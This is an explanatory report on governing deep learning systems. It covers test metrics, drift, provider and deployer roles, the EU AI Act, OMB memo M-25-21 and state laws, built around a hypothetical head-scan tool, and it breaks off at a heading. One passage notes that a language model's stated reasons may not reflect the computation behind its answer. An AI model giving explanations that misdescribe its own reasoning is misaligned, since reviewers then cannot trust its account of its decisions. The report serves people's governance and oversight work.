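# Governing deep learning systems that affect people: context of use, stakes, documentation, testing and human oversight

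## Why deep learning systems need checks of their own, and who requires them

A deep learning system is software that relies mainly on a neural network with many layers, a kind of program that developers train on data instead of writing rule by rule. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, employers to rank job applicants, police forces to match faces, and public bodies to answer citizens' questions. Governing one means deciding whether an organisation should use it for a given job, on what conditions, and who will monitor it afterwards. With ordinary software, organisations already write down what the program must do, check that it does so, and fix the faults. Much of this routine also works for deep learning systems, and where it fails, the cause is usually the way a network learns its behaviour.

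### How a network learns

A hypothetical hospital makes 20,000 head scans a year, and 1,000 of them (5%) show bleeding. It buys a tool that marks each scan as suspicious or clear before a radiologist makes the diagnosis.

A scan enters the tool's network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Each unit in the first layer takes some of those numbers, multiplies them by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, typically replacing a negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, and so on, until the last layer produces a single number between 0 and 1, which the developers read as the probability of bleeding.

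At the start the weights are random and the output is worthless. To train the network, developers feed it scans that experts have already labelled, and a training program computes a penalty for each answer. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. For a scan that does show bleeding, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and an output of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The program then works out how the average penalty L would respond to a small change in each weight w, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

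new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After many rounds the penalty stops falling, and the developers usually freeze the weights. From then on the network only runs the forward calculation. The large language models behind chatbots learn in the same way, but each example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to give answers that people or other models rate as good. Such models are general-purpose, meaning that organisations can use them for many tasks that the provider never specified.

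A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a good score on those examples is weak evidence of how it will perform on a hospital's new patients. Developers therefore hold back some labelled data. The current text of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines training, validation and testing data separately. Under these definitions, training data are used to fit the weights, validation data to help tune settings such as the step size, and testing data to evaluate the system independently before release.

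After training, someone at the provider or the hospital still has to choose the threshold above which the tool marks a scan. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but also raises more false alarms, and the network does not learn the right trade-off between the two.

### What the test figures mean

Suppose the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects, so the tool marks 900 of the 1,000 scans with bleeding and misses 100. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a system correctly leaves unmarked, so of the 19,000 scans without bleeding, the tool leaves 17,100 unmarked and marks 1,900 by mistake.

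The radiologist, though, sees marks, and wants to know how far to trust one. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 900 out of 2,800, or 32%. A salesperson could truthfully call this tool 90% accurate, and yet two of every three marks are false alarms. (A tool that never marked anything would be 95% accurate, which is a good reason to distrust the single figure.)

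Calibration is how closely the probabilities a system gives match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If the tool gives 500 scans a 20% probability of bleeding, about 100 of them should show bleeding. Poor calibration matters a good deal when a doctor weighs that 20% against other evidence. It does little harm when staff see only whether a scan has been marked, provided someone has used real results to choose the threshold for marking.

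### Where ordinary software checks fall short

An auditor of a payroll program can find the line that computes overtime and compare it with the contract. The head-scan tool has no line that describes a bleed, because its behaviour depends on weights that were learned from data and that nobody wrote. The network can therefore learn shortcuts. If most of the bleeding scans in the training data came from the emergency department's scanner, the network could learn to recognise that scanner's image noise and still do well on test scans from the same hospital. Reading the code would not expose the problem, but testing on scans from elsewhere might. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum on AI in US federal agencies usually known as M-25-21, bases its legal scope on the same distinction between learned behaviour and written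 rules. It covers machine learning of every kind, however simple the model, and excludes systems that follow only rules written by people.

The weights are also hard to interpret, because a network may have millions or billions of them and no single one corresponds to a reason that a doctor or an applicant would recognise. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, cites this problem as one reason for legislating. It says that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether a job applicant or a benefit claimant was treated unfairly. Researchers have partial remedies, such as maps of the image regions that most affected an output. A language model can also give a reason on request, but it generates that text as it generates any other, and the text may not describe the computation behind the answer. Reviewers therefore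 often have to check the output against independent evidence instead of inspecting the reasoning.

A system's performance also depends on the data it receives in use. If the hospital replaces its scanners, the new images may differ from those in the training set, and sensitivity may fall with no fault in the software. Such a difference is called distribution shift, or drift when it develops after a system has gone into use. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a change in the mix of patients changes the probability that a marked scan shows bleeding. If the tool is moved to an outpatient clinic that also makes 20,000 scans a year, only 1% of them with bleeding, it will mark 180 true cases and 1,980 false ones, and the positive predictive value will drop from 32% to 8%. Because test results depend on the population as well as the system, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's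 figures alone.

Finally, the provider can change the system after the hospital has tested it. It can retrain the network and send out new weights overnight, while the radiologist's screen looks the same as before. If the software runs on the provider's servers or calls another company's general-purpose model, the hospital may not have to install anything. The new version may be better on average but worse for some group of patients, and the hospital's earlier tests covered only the old version.

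Lawmakers have set different rules for which changes require a new assessment. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. An update that the provider planned and assessed in advance therefore does not count, though the instructions for use must describe it. Vought's term, "significant modification", is wider and also covers changes to the conditions or context of use that make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. Under that definition, moving the hospital's tool to the outpatient clinic can count as a modification even if the software stays the same.

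These difficulties occur together in a deep network, and each makes the others harder to catch, though none is entirely unique to deep learning. A credit score fitted by simple regression is also learned from data, and ordinary software is also updated often. But an analyst can understand a ten-variable regression by reading it, and engineers who update ordinary software can generally say which behaviour they meant to change.

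### Who is responsible, and for what questions

Three roles recur in the rules.

- The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The company that sells the head-scan tool is one.
- The deployer uses a system in its own work, as the hospital does.
- An affected person is someone about whom or for whom the output is used, whether or not they use the system themselves. The patient in the scanner is one, and may never learn that the tool exists.

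A hospital that builds its own tool and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer under the AI Act. The names for roles also vary between rules. Colorado's law uses "developers" and "consumers", and M-25-21 uses "vendors" and "agencies".

The split matters because the provider knows what went into the training data and how the tests came out, while the deployer knows its own patients, how rushed its radiologists are at night, and what happens to a scan that the tool leaves unmarked. The deployer's governance team needs answers to all of the following questions, and neither party can answer them all alone.

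1. Where and for whom does the organisation use the system? Without this, no test figure has a meaning.
2. What do errors cost, and who bears the cost? A missed bleed and a false alarm are both errors, and they harm different people in different ways.
3. What have the provider and the deployer written down? Since nobody can read the behaviour off the code, the record of data, results and known limits has to stand in for it.
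4. What has anyone tested, on which version and on whose data?
5. Who oversees the system, and can that person overrule it or switch it off?

### What the law requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies uses of AI by risk. It bans some, such as indiscriminately scraping face images to build facial recognition databases. Among the systems it allows, high-risk ones face the strictest requirements. A system can be classified as high-risk by two routes, and the rules for each have had different start dates since Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026.

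The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on credit and identifying people by their faces at a distance. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document that judgement before release. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt. The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The head-scan tool would normally fall into this group, as a medical device. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people equally well and some of the Act's duties may be relaxed, so the list of duties for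 a medical tool is not yet final.

The high-risk duties were postponed partly because technical standards were late, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* explains. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to any deployer in the EU. The bans do apply, most of them since February 2025, and so does Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI. The 2026 amendment softened Article 4. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it.

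Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a listed system placed on the EU market before 2 December 2027 must meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that buys a ranking tool in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without the provider ever having to supply the documents the Act requires. Such a buyer would do well to ask for them in the contract.

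The United States has no comparable general statute. M-25-21, a memorandum that the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025, binds federal agencies in their own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on, among other things, health, safety, civil rights or access to jobs and services. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, face matching by police, eligibility for benefits and federal hiring. If the invented hospital were federal, its tool would be presumed high-impact, and an official who thought the marks were not a principal basis for the diagnosis would have to document that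 finding in writing.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses, and must safely stop any use that does not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can waive individual practices after a written risk assessment. The memorandum also advises agencies buying a system to document its known limits and the origin of its data, and to check that the vendor did not train it on the test data (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025).

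For private deployers in the US, the nearest rules come from the states. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the replacement applies from 1 January 2027 to tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Developers must supply documentation and report material updates, and deployers must give notice and, after an adverse outcome, an explanation and a human review on request. California's rules start on the same day, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) shows that their threshold is much higher, because they cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. If a recruiter understands a tool's ranking, weighs it with other information and has the authority to depart from it, California's rules do not cover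 the tool, but Colorado's probably do, because the ranking still affects who gets the job.

Colorado's position is not quite settled. The state's detailed rules were still in draft in October, when Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would override state AI laws.

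South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration, lists duties for high-impact AI that include risk management, explainability measures, human oversight and record-keeping. According to the guide, the ministry in charge is generally deferring fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as loss of life.

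The table matches the five questions to the two most detailed sets of rules. It includes all seven OMB practices, some split across rows.

| Question | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | M-25-21, high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where and for whom? | Intended purpose in the instructions (Art. 13); data suited to the setting (Art. 10) | Purpose and expected benefit in the impact assessment; feedback from users and the public |
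| What do errors cost? | Risk management (Art. 9); fundamental rights impact assessment by some deployers (Art. 27) | Impact assessment, with independent review and a signature accepting the risk |
| What is on record? | Technical documentation (Art. 11); logs (Art. 12); instructions for use (Art. 13) | Summary of data and model capability in the impact assessment |
| What did anyone test? | Tests against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand (Art. 9); accuracy and robustness (Art. 15) | Testing before deployment that reflects expected real-world outcomes |
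| Who oversees it? | Human oversight, including a way to stop the system (Art. 14); monitoring by deployer and provider (Arts. 26, 72) | Operator training; human oversight and a fail-safe where practicable; ongoing monitoring; human review and appeal |

The requirements in the columns are similar, but they apply to different parties. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act apply mainly to the provider, and the deployer learns much of what it knows about the system from the instructions for use. M-25-21 requires the agency that uses the system to follow its practices, regardless of what the vendor discloses. An agency that cannot see the code, the model or the data must still test the system, for example by running its own cases through the service and checking the outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results.

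## Defining the context of use

A system's context of use is the task an organisation uses it for, its users, the people it affects, its inputs, its setting and its place in the decision. The deployer has to define this first, because nobody can choose test cases, weigh errors or train staff without knowing how the tool will be used. A description such as "helps radiologists detect bleeding" is too vague, because the hospital with 20,000 head scans a year could install its tool in at least three ways that fit those words, and each would need different safeguards.

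### One model, three uses

The model, the threshold and the patients stay the same, so the tool still marks 900 of the year's 1,000 scans with bleeding and 1,900 scans without bleeding. This example also assumes that a radiologist working alone finds 95% of bleeds and raises no false alarms, and that the bleeds the radiologist misses are no harder for the tool to detect than any others. The last assumption favors the tool, since a faint bleed is probably hard for both.

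The hospital could use the tool as a check after the radiologist records a finding, with the software showing its marks on the scans that the radiologist called clear. Of the 50 bleeds that the radiologist missed, the tool marks 45. It also marks 1,900 scans without bleeding, so someone has to look again at 1,945 scans to find 45 bleeds, or about 43 scans for each bleed. The positive predictive value drops from 32% to 2.3% because the radiologist has already found most of the true cases. The marks appear too late to bias the recorded finding, though radiologists who expect a second check may read faster. A more likely problem is that people who find nothing in 42 of every 43 scans they recheck will stop looking carefully.

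The mark can do more harm if it appears before the reading, as the hospital plans. Without the tool, radiologists would find 855 of the 900 bleeds it marks and 95 of the 100 it leaves unmarked. The marks can therefore help them find at most 45 more bleeds. If they come to trust the tool and skim unmarked scans, they can miss up to 95 that they would have found alone. The net effect depends on how radiologists read unmarked scans, which the tool's sensitivity doesn't measure.

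The tool could also order the night queue. Suppose 20 scans are waiting, one of them shows bleeding, and a single radiologist needs ten minutes for each. In arrival order, the patient with the bleed waits 95 minutes on average before the radiologist opens the scan. If marked scans go first, the wait falls to about 10 minutes when the tool marks the bleed and rises to about 105 when it does not. A missed patient's wait can grow further, because new scans arrive all night and every newly marked one goes ahead. The tool must be fast in this use too, because a mark that arrives after the radiologist has opened the scan is useless.

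The hospital would have to measure something different in each case: how many missed bleeds staff recover per second look, whether radiologists diagnose better with the marks than without them, or how long patients wait. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe a similar gap in American courts. A risk score may predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, but the court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Judges do not follow the scores consistently. Some may defer to them, some depart from them in biased ways and some ignore them, so a developer's promise about racial disparities in the scores may not hold for the decisions. Selbst and colleagues say a developer falls into the framing trap by evaluating only part of the system that affects people.

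### Writing a testable statement

A context-of-use statement is testable if someone who didn't help write it could sort every case in last night's records into permitted and not permitted. The hospital's statement for marks shown before the reading might look like this.

| Element | The hospital's entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark each scan as suspicious or clear for fresh bleeding inside the skull, with no opinion on cause or treatment | Compare marks with final diagnoses |
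| Inputs and equipment | CT scans without contrast dye, from two named scanners | Scanner and settings recorded in the image file |
| Users and skill | Radiologists, and senior trainees who have completed the tool's training course | Log-ins against the training register |
| Affected people | Adults sent by the emergency department and wards: 20,000 scans a year, about 5% with bleeding | Age, source of referral and quarterly bleeding rate |
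| Place in the decision | The mark appears when the radiologist opens the scan; the radiologist reads every scan in full and makes the diagnosis | Time stamps of the mark, the opening and the report |
| Without the system | The same radiologists read the same scans unaided; emergency doctors phone about urgent patients | Results and waiting times from the six months before installation |
| Excluded uses | Discharging a patient because a scan is unmarked; ordering the queue; scans from the outpatient clinic | Discharge times against report times; source of each scan |
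| Foreseeable misuse | Emergency doctors act on the mark before the report; radiologists skim unmarked scans | Who viewed the mark and when; reading times with and without a mark |

The entry on what happens without the system is easy to neglect, but it can change the estimated benefit. The 95-minute wait above is based on the radiologist taking scans in arrival order. If emergency doctors already phone about patients they are worried about, many of those patients skip the queue without the tool, and it mainly helps patients whose bleeds nobody suspected. A vendor's comparison with a queue read in arrival order would then overstate the benefit to this hospital.

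Excluded uses and foreseeable misuse also need separate entries, because exclusions are rules the hospital makes and misuse is what it predicts people will do despite them. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. For example, an emergency doctor who can see the mark at three in the morning, when the radiologist is busy, will be tempted to act on it. Hiding the mark from the emergency department's screens until the report is ready would probably work better than a stricter rule.

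The statement also needs an owner and a date, because scanners, staff and referral patterns change. Some deployers will be legally required to keep such facts current. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. Those deployers must complete the assessment before use and update it if relevant elements change.

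### Whether the system can do the task

A context-of-use statement can be precise throughout and still describe a product that does not work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that policy debates often skip this possibility and go straight to fairness, explanation or malicious use. One of their examples is audits of hiring tools, which mainly check whether the selection rate for protected groups is at least 80% of the rate for others. These audits rarely test whether the tool predicts anything relevant to the job, so a program that picked applicants at random would usually pass.

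To show how products fail, Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, from a crowdsourced repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. In each case, the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, and they sorted the cases by cause. Some systems were given impossible tasks, and some had faults in design or construction. Others failed after deployment, under new conditions or deliberate attacks. In other cases, the vendor had overstated or misrepresented what the product could do. Some failures caused harm on a large scale, as when Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud.

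The researchers selected cases for failure, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often deployed systems fail. It also ends in 2021, and models have improved greatly since then. Better models should reduce the engineering failures, but they cannot extract information that the input does not contain. Raji and colleagues give the example of trying to infer criminality from a photograph of a face, when there is no plausible link between the two. They consider "fitness for a product's intended use" an incomplete definition of a working product, because some intended uses are impossible and a vendor can choose a specification that does not solve the buyer's problem.

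The governance team should therefore ask what reason there is to think the inputs contain the information the task requires. Fresh blood usually looks bright on a CT scan, so there is good reason to think this of the head-scan tool. For a tool that scores applicants' honesty from a video interview, the team would need a great deal of evidence that the video contains the required information before discussing error rates.

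With general-purpose models, the doubt is more often about whether the model can do the particular job. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces Raji and colleagues' list of failures and adds that representative tests are hard to design for systems with so many uses. Its example is a language model's bar exam result, which fell to a substantially lower percentile when compared with first-time candidates who had passed. That model is now old, but a buyer can still be misled by a score whose comparison group has little in common with the buyer's own staff.

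### Moving a system to a new setting

At an outpatient clinic, where bleeds are rarer, a larger share of the head-scan tool's marks would be false alarms, and its accuracy could fall too. The people and institutions around the tool would also differ, and this difference concerns Selbst and colleagues. Their "portability trap" is the failure to understand that a technical solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another.

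Selbst and colleagues trace the trap partly to programmers' training, in which they learn to value reusable code, and partly to the practice of grouping machine learning problems by type. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an applicant will make a bad employee is a yes-or-no classification problem in each case, so one algorithm can seem to suit all three. But a false positive in a criminal court can keep someone locked up, while an employer who wrongly shortlists an applicant loses an hour on an interview. Selbst and colleagues think that even two courts may differ too much in their local concerns about fairness for a tool to transfer well. Engineers' methods for adapting a model to new data represent the new context only as a statistical shift in inputs and labels. Retraining can't solve the problem at the outpatient clinic, where the patient may have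 gone home before anyone sees the mark.

Selbst and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they tested no system. Taken literally, the argument would leave little room for buying software, since vendors always design it somewhere else. It is more useful as an instruction to rewrite the context-of-use statement before moving a system to a new setting, then check, row by row, which of the old test results still apply.

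Agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, can also fail when their context of use changes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025. After a poor start, better models and oversight tools substantially improved the results in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then did nearly the same task for different customers at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote, not a controlled comparison.

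### The provider's intended purpose

Under the EU AI Act, the provider sets out the context of use as part of a system's "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The sales material is worth keeping because a promise on a vendor's slide can count as part of the purpose. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers must use a high-risk system only as its provider intended. If the head-scan vendor describes its system as a tool for ordering the queue, the hospital cannot simply show the system's marks during the reading.

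Defining the context of use is harder for a chatbot or office assistant that providers sell for almost any purpose. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, covers such products. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk. This applies especially where the system is capable of those uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them. A provider cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote the excluded use. For instance, a company could not rely on a ban on applicant screening if its website showed a recruiter asking the assistant for the five best candidates.

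In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks this presumption may be hard to rebut. The firm notes that many providers advertise their general tools for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

Under the draft, the European Commission would also classify several AI components as one system where together they materially influence a decision about a person, including when the components are linked agents. An employer that uses one model to extract facts from CVs and another to score them should therefore write one statement for the whole chain. Adding a human reviewer to the chain does not change its purpose.

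The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December, so the wording of paragraph 12 may still change.

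### How a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose a company pays for a general-purpose assistant to help with office work. A recruiter pastes in 300 job applications, asks the assistant to score each one out of 100 and interviews the top ten. The company now has an applicant-ranking system, which is high-risk under the Act, even though nobody there has trained a model or written any code.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets out when a deployer takes on the provider's duties. This happens when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system (though a contract can allocate the duties differently), substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third case can apply to the recruiter's company. The hospital has to watch for the second,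 because reconfiguring a queue-ordering tool to show marks during the reading could count as a substantial modification.

Once the company counts as the provider of that specific system, the original provider no longer does. The original provider must still cooperate, and since the July amendment the Act lists what this includes: adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

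Under Article 25 and the draft guidelines, the recruiter's legal position depends heavily on the vendor's materials. If the vendor sells the assistant for every purpose and excludes nothing, the system is already high-risk, the vendor remains its provider and the company is only a deployer. If the vendor clearly and consistently rules out high-risk uses, the company becomes the provider and has no right to the vendor's help. If the vendor bans the use in its terms but promotes it in advertising, the vendor should remain responsible, but the company may have to argue the point. DLA Piper puts more weight on the user, who in its view defines the purpose of a multi-purpose tool and so may take on the provider's duties.

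Those duties would be hard for an employer to meet. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), it is difficult to imagine how a deployer in this position could fulfil them all, even with the original provider's cooperation. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked through the requirements with software and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, using the example of a recruitment system that relies on another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. The firm that builds such a system is responsible for compliance, but it struggles to get the technical information it needs as evidence, both before and after release. The July amendment should help where the duty to cooperate applies.

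It is also unclear how much use triggers the change of role. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, written before the draft guidelines, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi asks whether one employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot, against Microsoft's policy, could make the whole company a provider. Management might learn of it only when a rejected applicant asked to see their data. Barry Scannell, a lawyer Bertuzzi interviewed, called these rules a potential "massive time bomb". The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The relevant duties start on 2 December 2027, so companies have a year to find out whether their recruiters use AI this way. They can then block the use, buy a tool from a vendor that accepts the provider's role, or take on that role deliberately.

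### The case against narrow definitions

A general-purpose assistant is useful partly because nobody has to list its uses in advance. An employee may translate a letter, check a spreadsheet and plan a meeting in one morning, and filling in a form for each task would take longer than the tasks themselves. Legal caution can restrict these tools further. According to CEE Legal Matters, some providers already forbid high-risk uses in their licences. Paragraph 12 gives them a reason to repeat the ban everywhere. If they did, a small charity with 40 applications to sort would lose an option that might have served applicants better than a tired manager working alone.

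The objection is stronger for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the parties have distinct roles. An agent that chooses its own steps and tools fits none of these assumptions well. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still starts from use, and says an agent's provider should ask what deployers will do with it and what other uses are reasonably foreseeable. For an agent that can operate any program on an office computer, the list of uses may be very long.

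An organisation can avoid much of the difficulty by matching the detail of its statement to the consequences of the use. An employer can permit ordinary office work in a single line and require a full statement only when an output bears on a particular person's job, money, health or rights. An agent may affect such a decision while pursuing another goal, so the employer can also limit which records it can open and which messages it can send, and specify which actions need a person's approval. For example, an agent without access to applicants' files cannot rank the applicants, even if a recruiter asks it to.

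Prohibiting undocumented uses still rules out some where the tool would have helped. The hospital excludes its outpatient clinic because it has no results from there, but the tool might well catch bleeds that the clinic now misses. The statement should therefore give the reason for each exclusion. Staff can then see that the clinic is excluded pending a test, whereas no test result would make it acceptable to send a patient home merely because the tool did not mark the scan.

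## Judging the stakes

The stakes of a use are how much harm the system's errors could do, and to whom. A governance team needs to estimate them early to decide how much testing, documentation and staff time the use deserves. In a hospital, a network that sorts canteen invoices may have the same error rate as one that marks head scans, but the scan network needs more thorough checking because its errors could harm patients.

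### Six things to estimate

Severity is how bad a single error is for the person it affects. A missed bleed can kill the patient, whereas a false alarm usually means a radiologist has to look again and occasionally means the patient needs another scan.

The probability of harm depends on both the tool's error rate and whether people catch its errors. The head-scan tool leaves 100 bleeds a year unmarked, but a patient comes to harm only if the radiologist misses the bleed too. That would be five patients a year if radiologists read unmarked scans as carefully as before, and more if they skim them.

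The number of people affected matters more for software than for a single official, because a model repeats its mistake on everyone who shares the feature that caused it. A caseworker who misreads a rule harms the claimants whose cases they handle, while Michigan's MIDAS system produced thousands of false fraud flags.

Whether a harm can be reversed depends on how soon the error is corrected as well as on the kind of harm. A benefits office can repay money that it withheld by mistake, but it can't undo an eviction that followed. Some reversible errors are never corrected because the person affected doesn't know about them. For example, a job applicant rarely finds out that a tool ranked them low.

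A tool can also harm one group more than others even when its average performance is good. Suppose 300 of the year's 1,000 bleeds occur in patients over 80, and the tool's sensitivity for them is only 80%. It misses 60 of their bleeds and 40 of the other 700. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, but patients over 80 have 30% of the bleeds and 60% of the misses. Age is in every hospital record, but to find a similar gap for ethnicity or disability, a deployer needs data whose use EU law normally restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, now lets deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases, including discrimination, but does not require them to look for these biases. Among other conditions, deployers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

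The last thing to estimate is how much the system's output determines the decision. Its influence ranges from very little, when an official sees a score only after signing the decision, to total, when a score triggers an automatic refusal. Most uses fall between these extremes, and official classification methods differ most in how they treat them.

### Three methods on one case

Suppose a public benefits office uses a tool to score each disability claim based on the claimant's records. The office pays the high-scoring claims without further checks, and an investigator looks into the rest.

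Under the AI Act, the provider first checks whether the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Since the July amendment, a system used solely for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The benefits tool is neither, so the provider turns to Annex III, which lists evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat this list as exhaustive, so Annex III does not cover an unlisted use, however harmful, until the Commission adds it through a formal amending act.

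A listed system can still escape through Article 6(3) if its provider shows that it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned letters into text;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the wording of a finished letter;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
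- it prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents that a caseworker will read.

None of the exempt systems poses a significant risk, for example because they do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision (quoted in Skadden's *AI Act Update*, 2026). The benefits tool fails on that ground, since its score determines who faces an investigation. It almost certainly fails on a second ground too, because scoring individuals from their personal records is profiling, which rules out the exemption. Having an official approve each score would not be enough to exempt the tool, although under the draft guidelines human involvement can help to show that a task is only procedural or preparatory.

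Vought's memorandum for US agencies, M-25-21, instead starts with the decision and whether the AI's output is a principal basis for it. A federal version of the benefits tool would be presumed high-impact, because the memorandum's list includes deciding on continued eligibility and detecting fraud. But every presumption on the list depends on the output being a "principal basis", and the memorandum gives no measure for that. An official could argue that a refusal is based on the investigator's findings and that the score only prompted the investigation. This argument is weak for claims that the office pays without any human check. It is more plausible for refusals, although the score is the only reason those claimants were investigated. The agency's chief AI officer could overturn the official's conclusion at any time, and the agency would have to publish a summary with its reasons.

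"Principal basis" is a stricter test than "materially influence". If a caseworker weighs a score alongside four other documents, the score may well change some outcomes without being a principal basis for any. The memorandum defines risk more broadly than it defines high-impact AI, and its definition of risk includes harm from a system that merely informs a decision or "silently declines to take an action". An agency can therefore recognise a system's risk and still have no duty to apply the minimum practices.

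Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put a system into production. Answers about the project, the system, the decision, its effects and the data add risk points, and an effect that is hard to reverse adds more than a brief one. Other answers earn points for mitigation, such as consulting stakeholders, checking data quality and offering a way to challenge decisions. Under the scoring rule as of 2025, a department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and otherwise deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

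| Level | Score | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely to be reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |

Suppose the benefits office's answers get 58% of the risk points, which is Level III. If they also get 82% of the mitigation points, the score falls to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3%, which is Level II. With 79% of the mitigation points, the tool would have stayed at Level III. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, while at Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. A department with good consultation and paperwork can therefore remove the official from the decision, even though a wrongly refused claimant still loses the same amount of money.

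The points method has four levels, where the other two methods sort uses into only two classes, so a government can match its demands to the stakes more closely. Staff who disagree about the total can also find which answer they disagree on. But somebody chose the weights by judgement beforehand, so the total is not a measurement of the stakes.

### Classifying the head-scan tool

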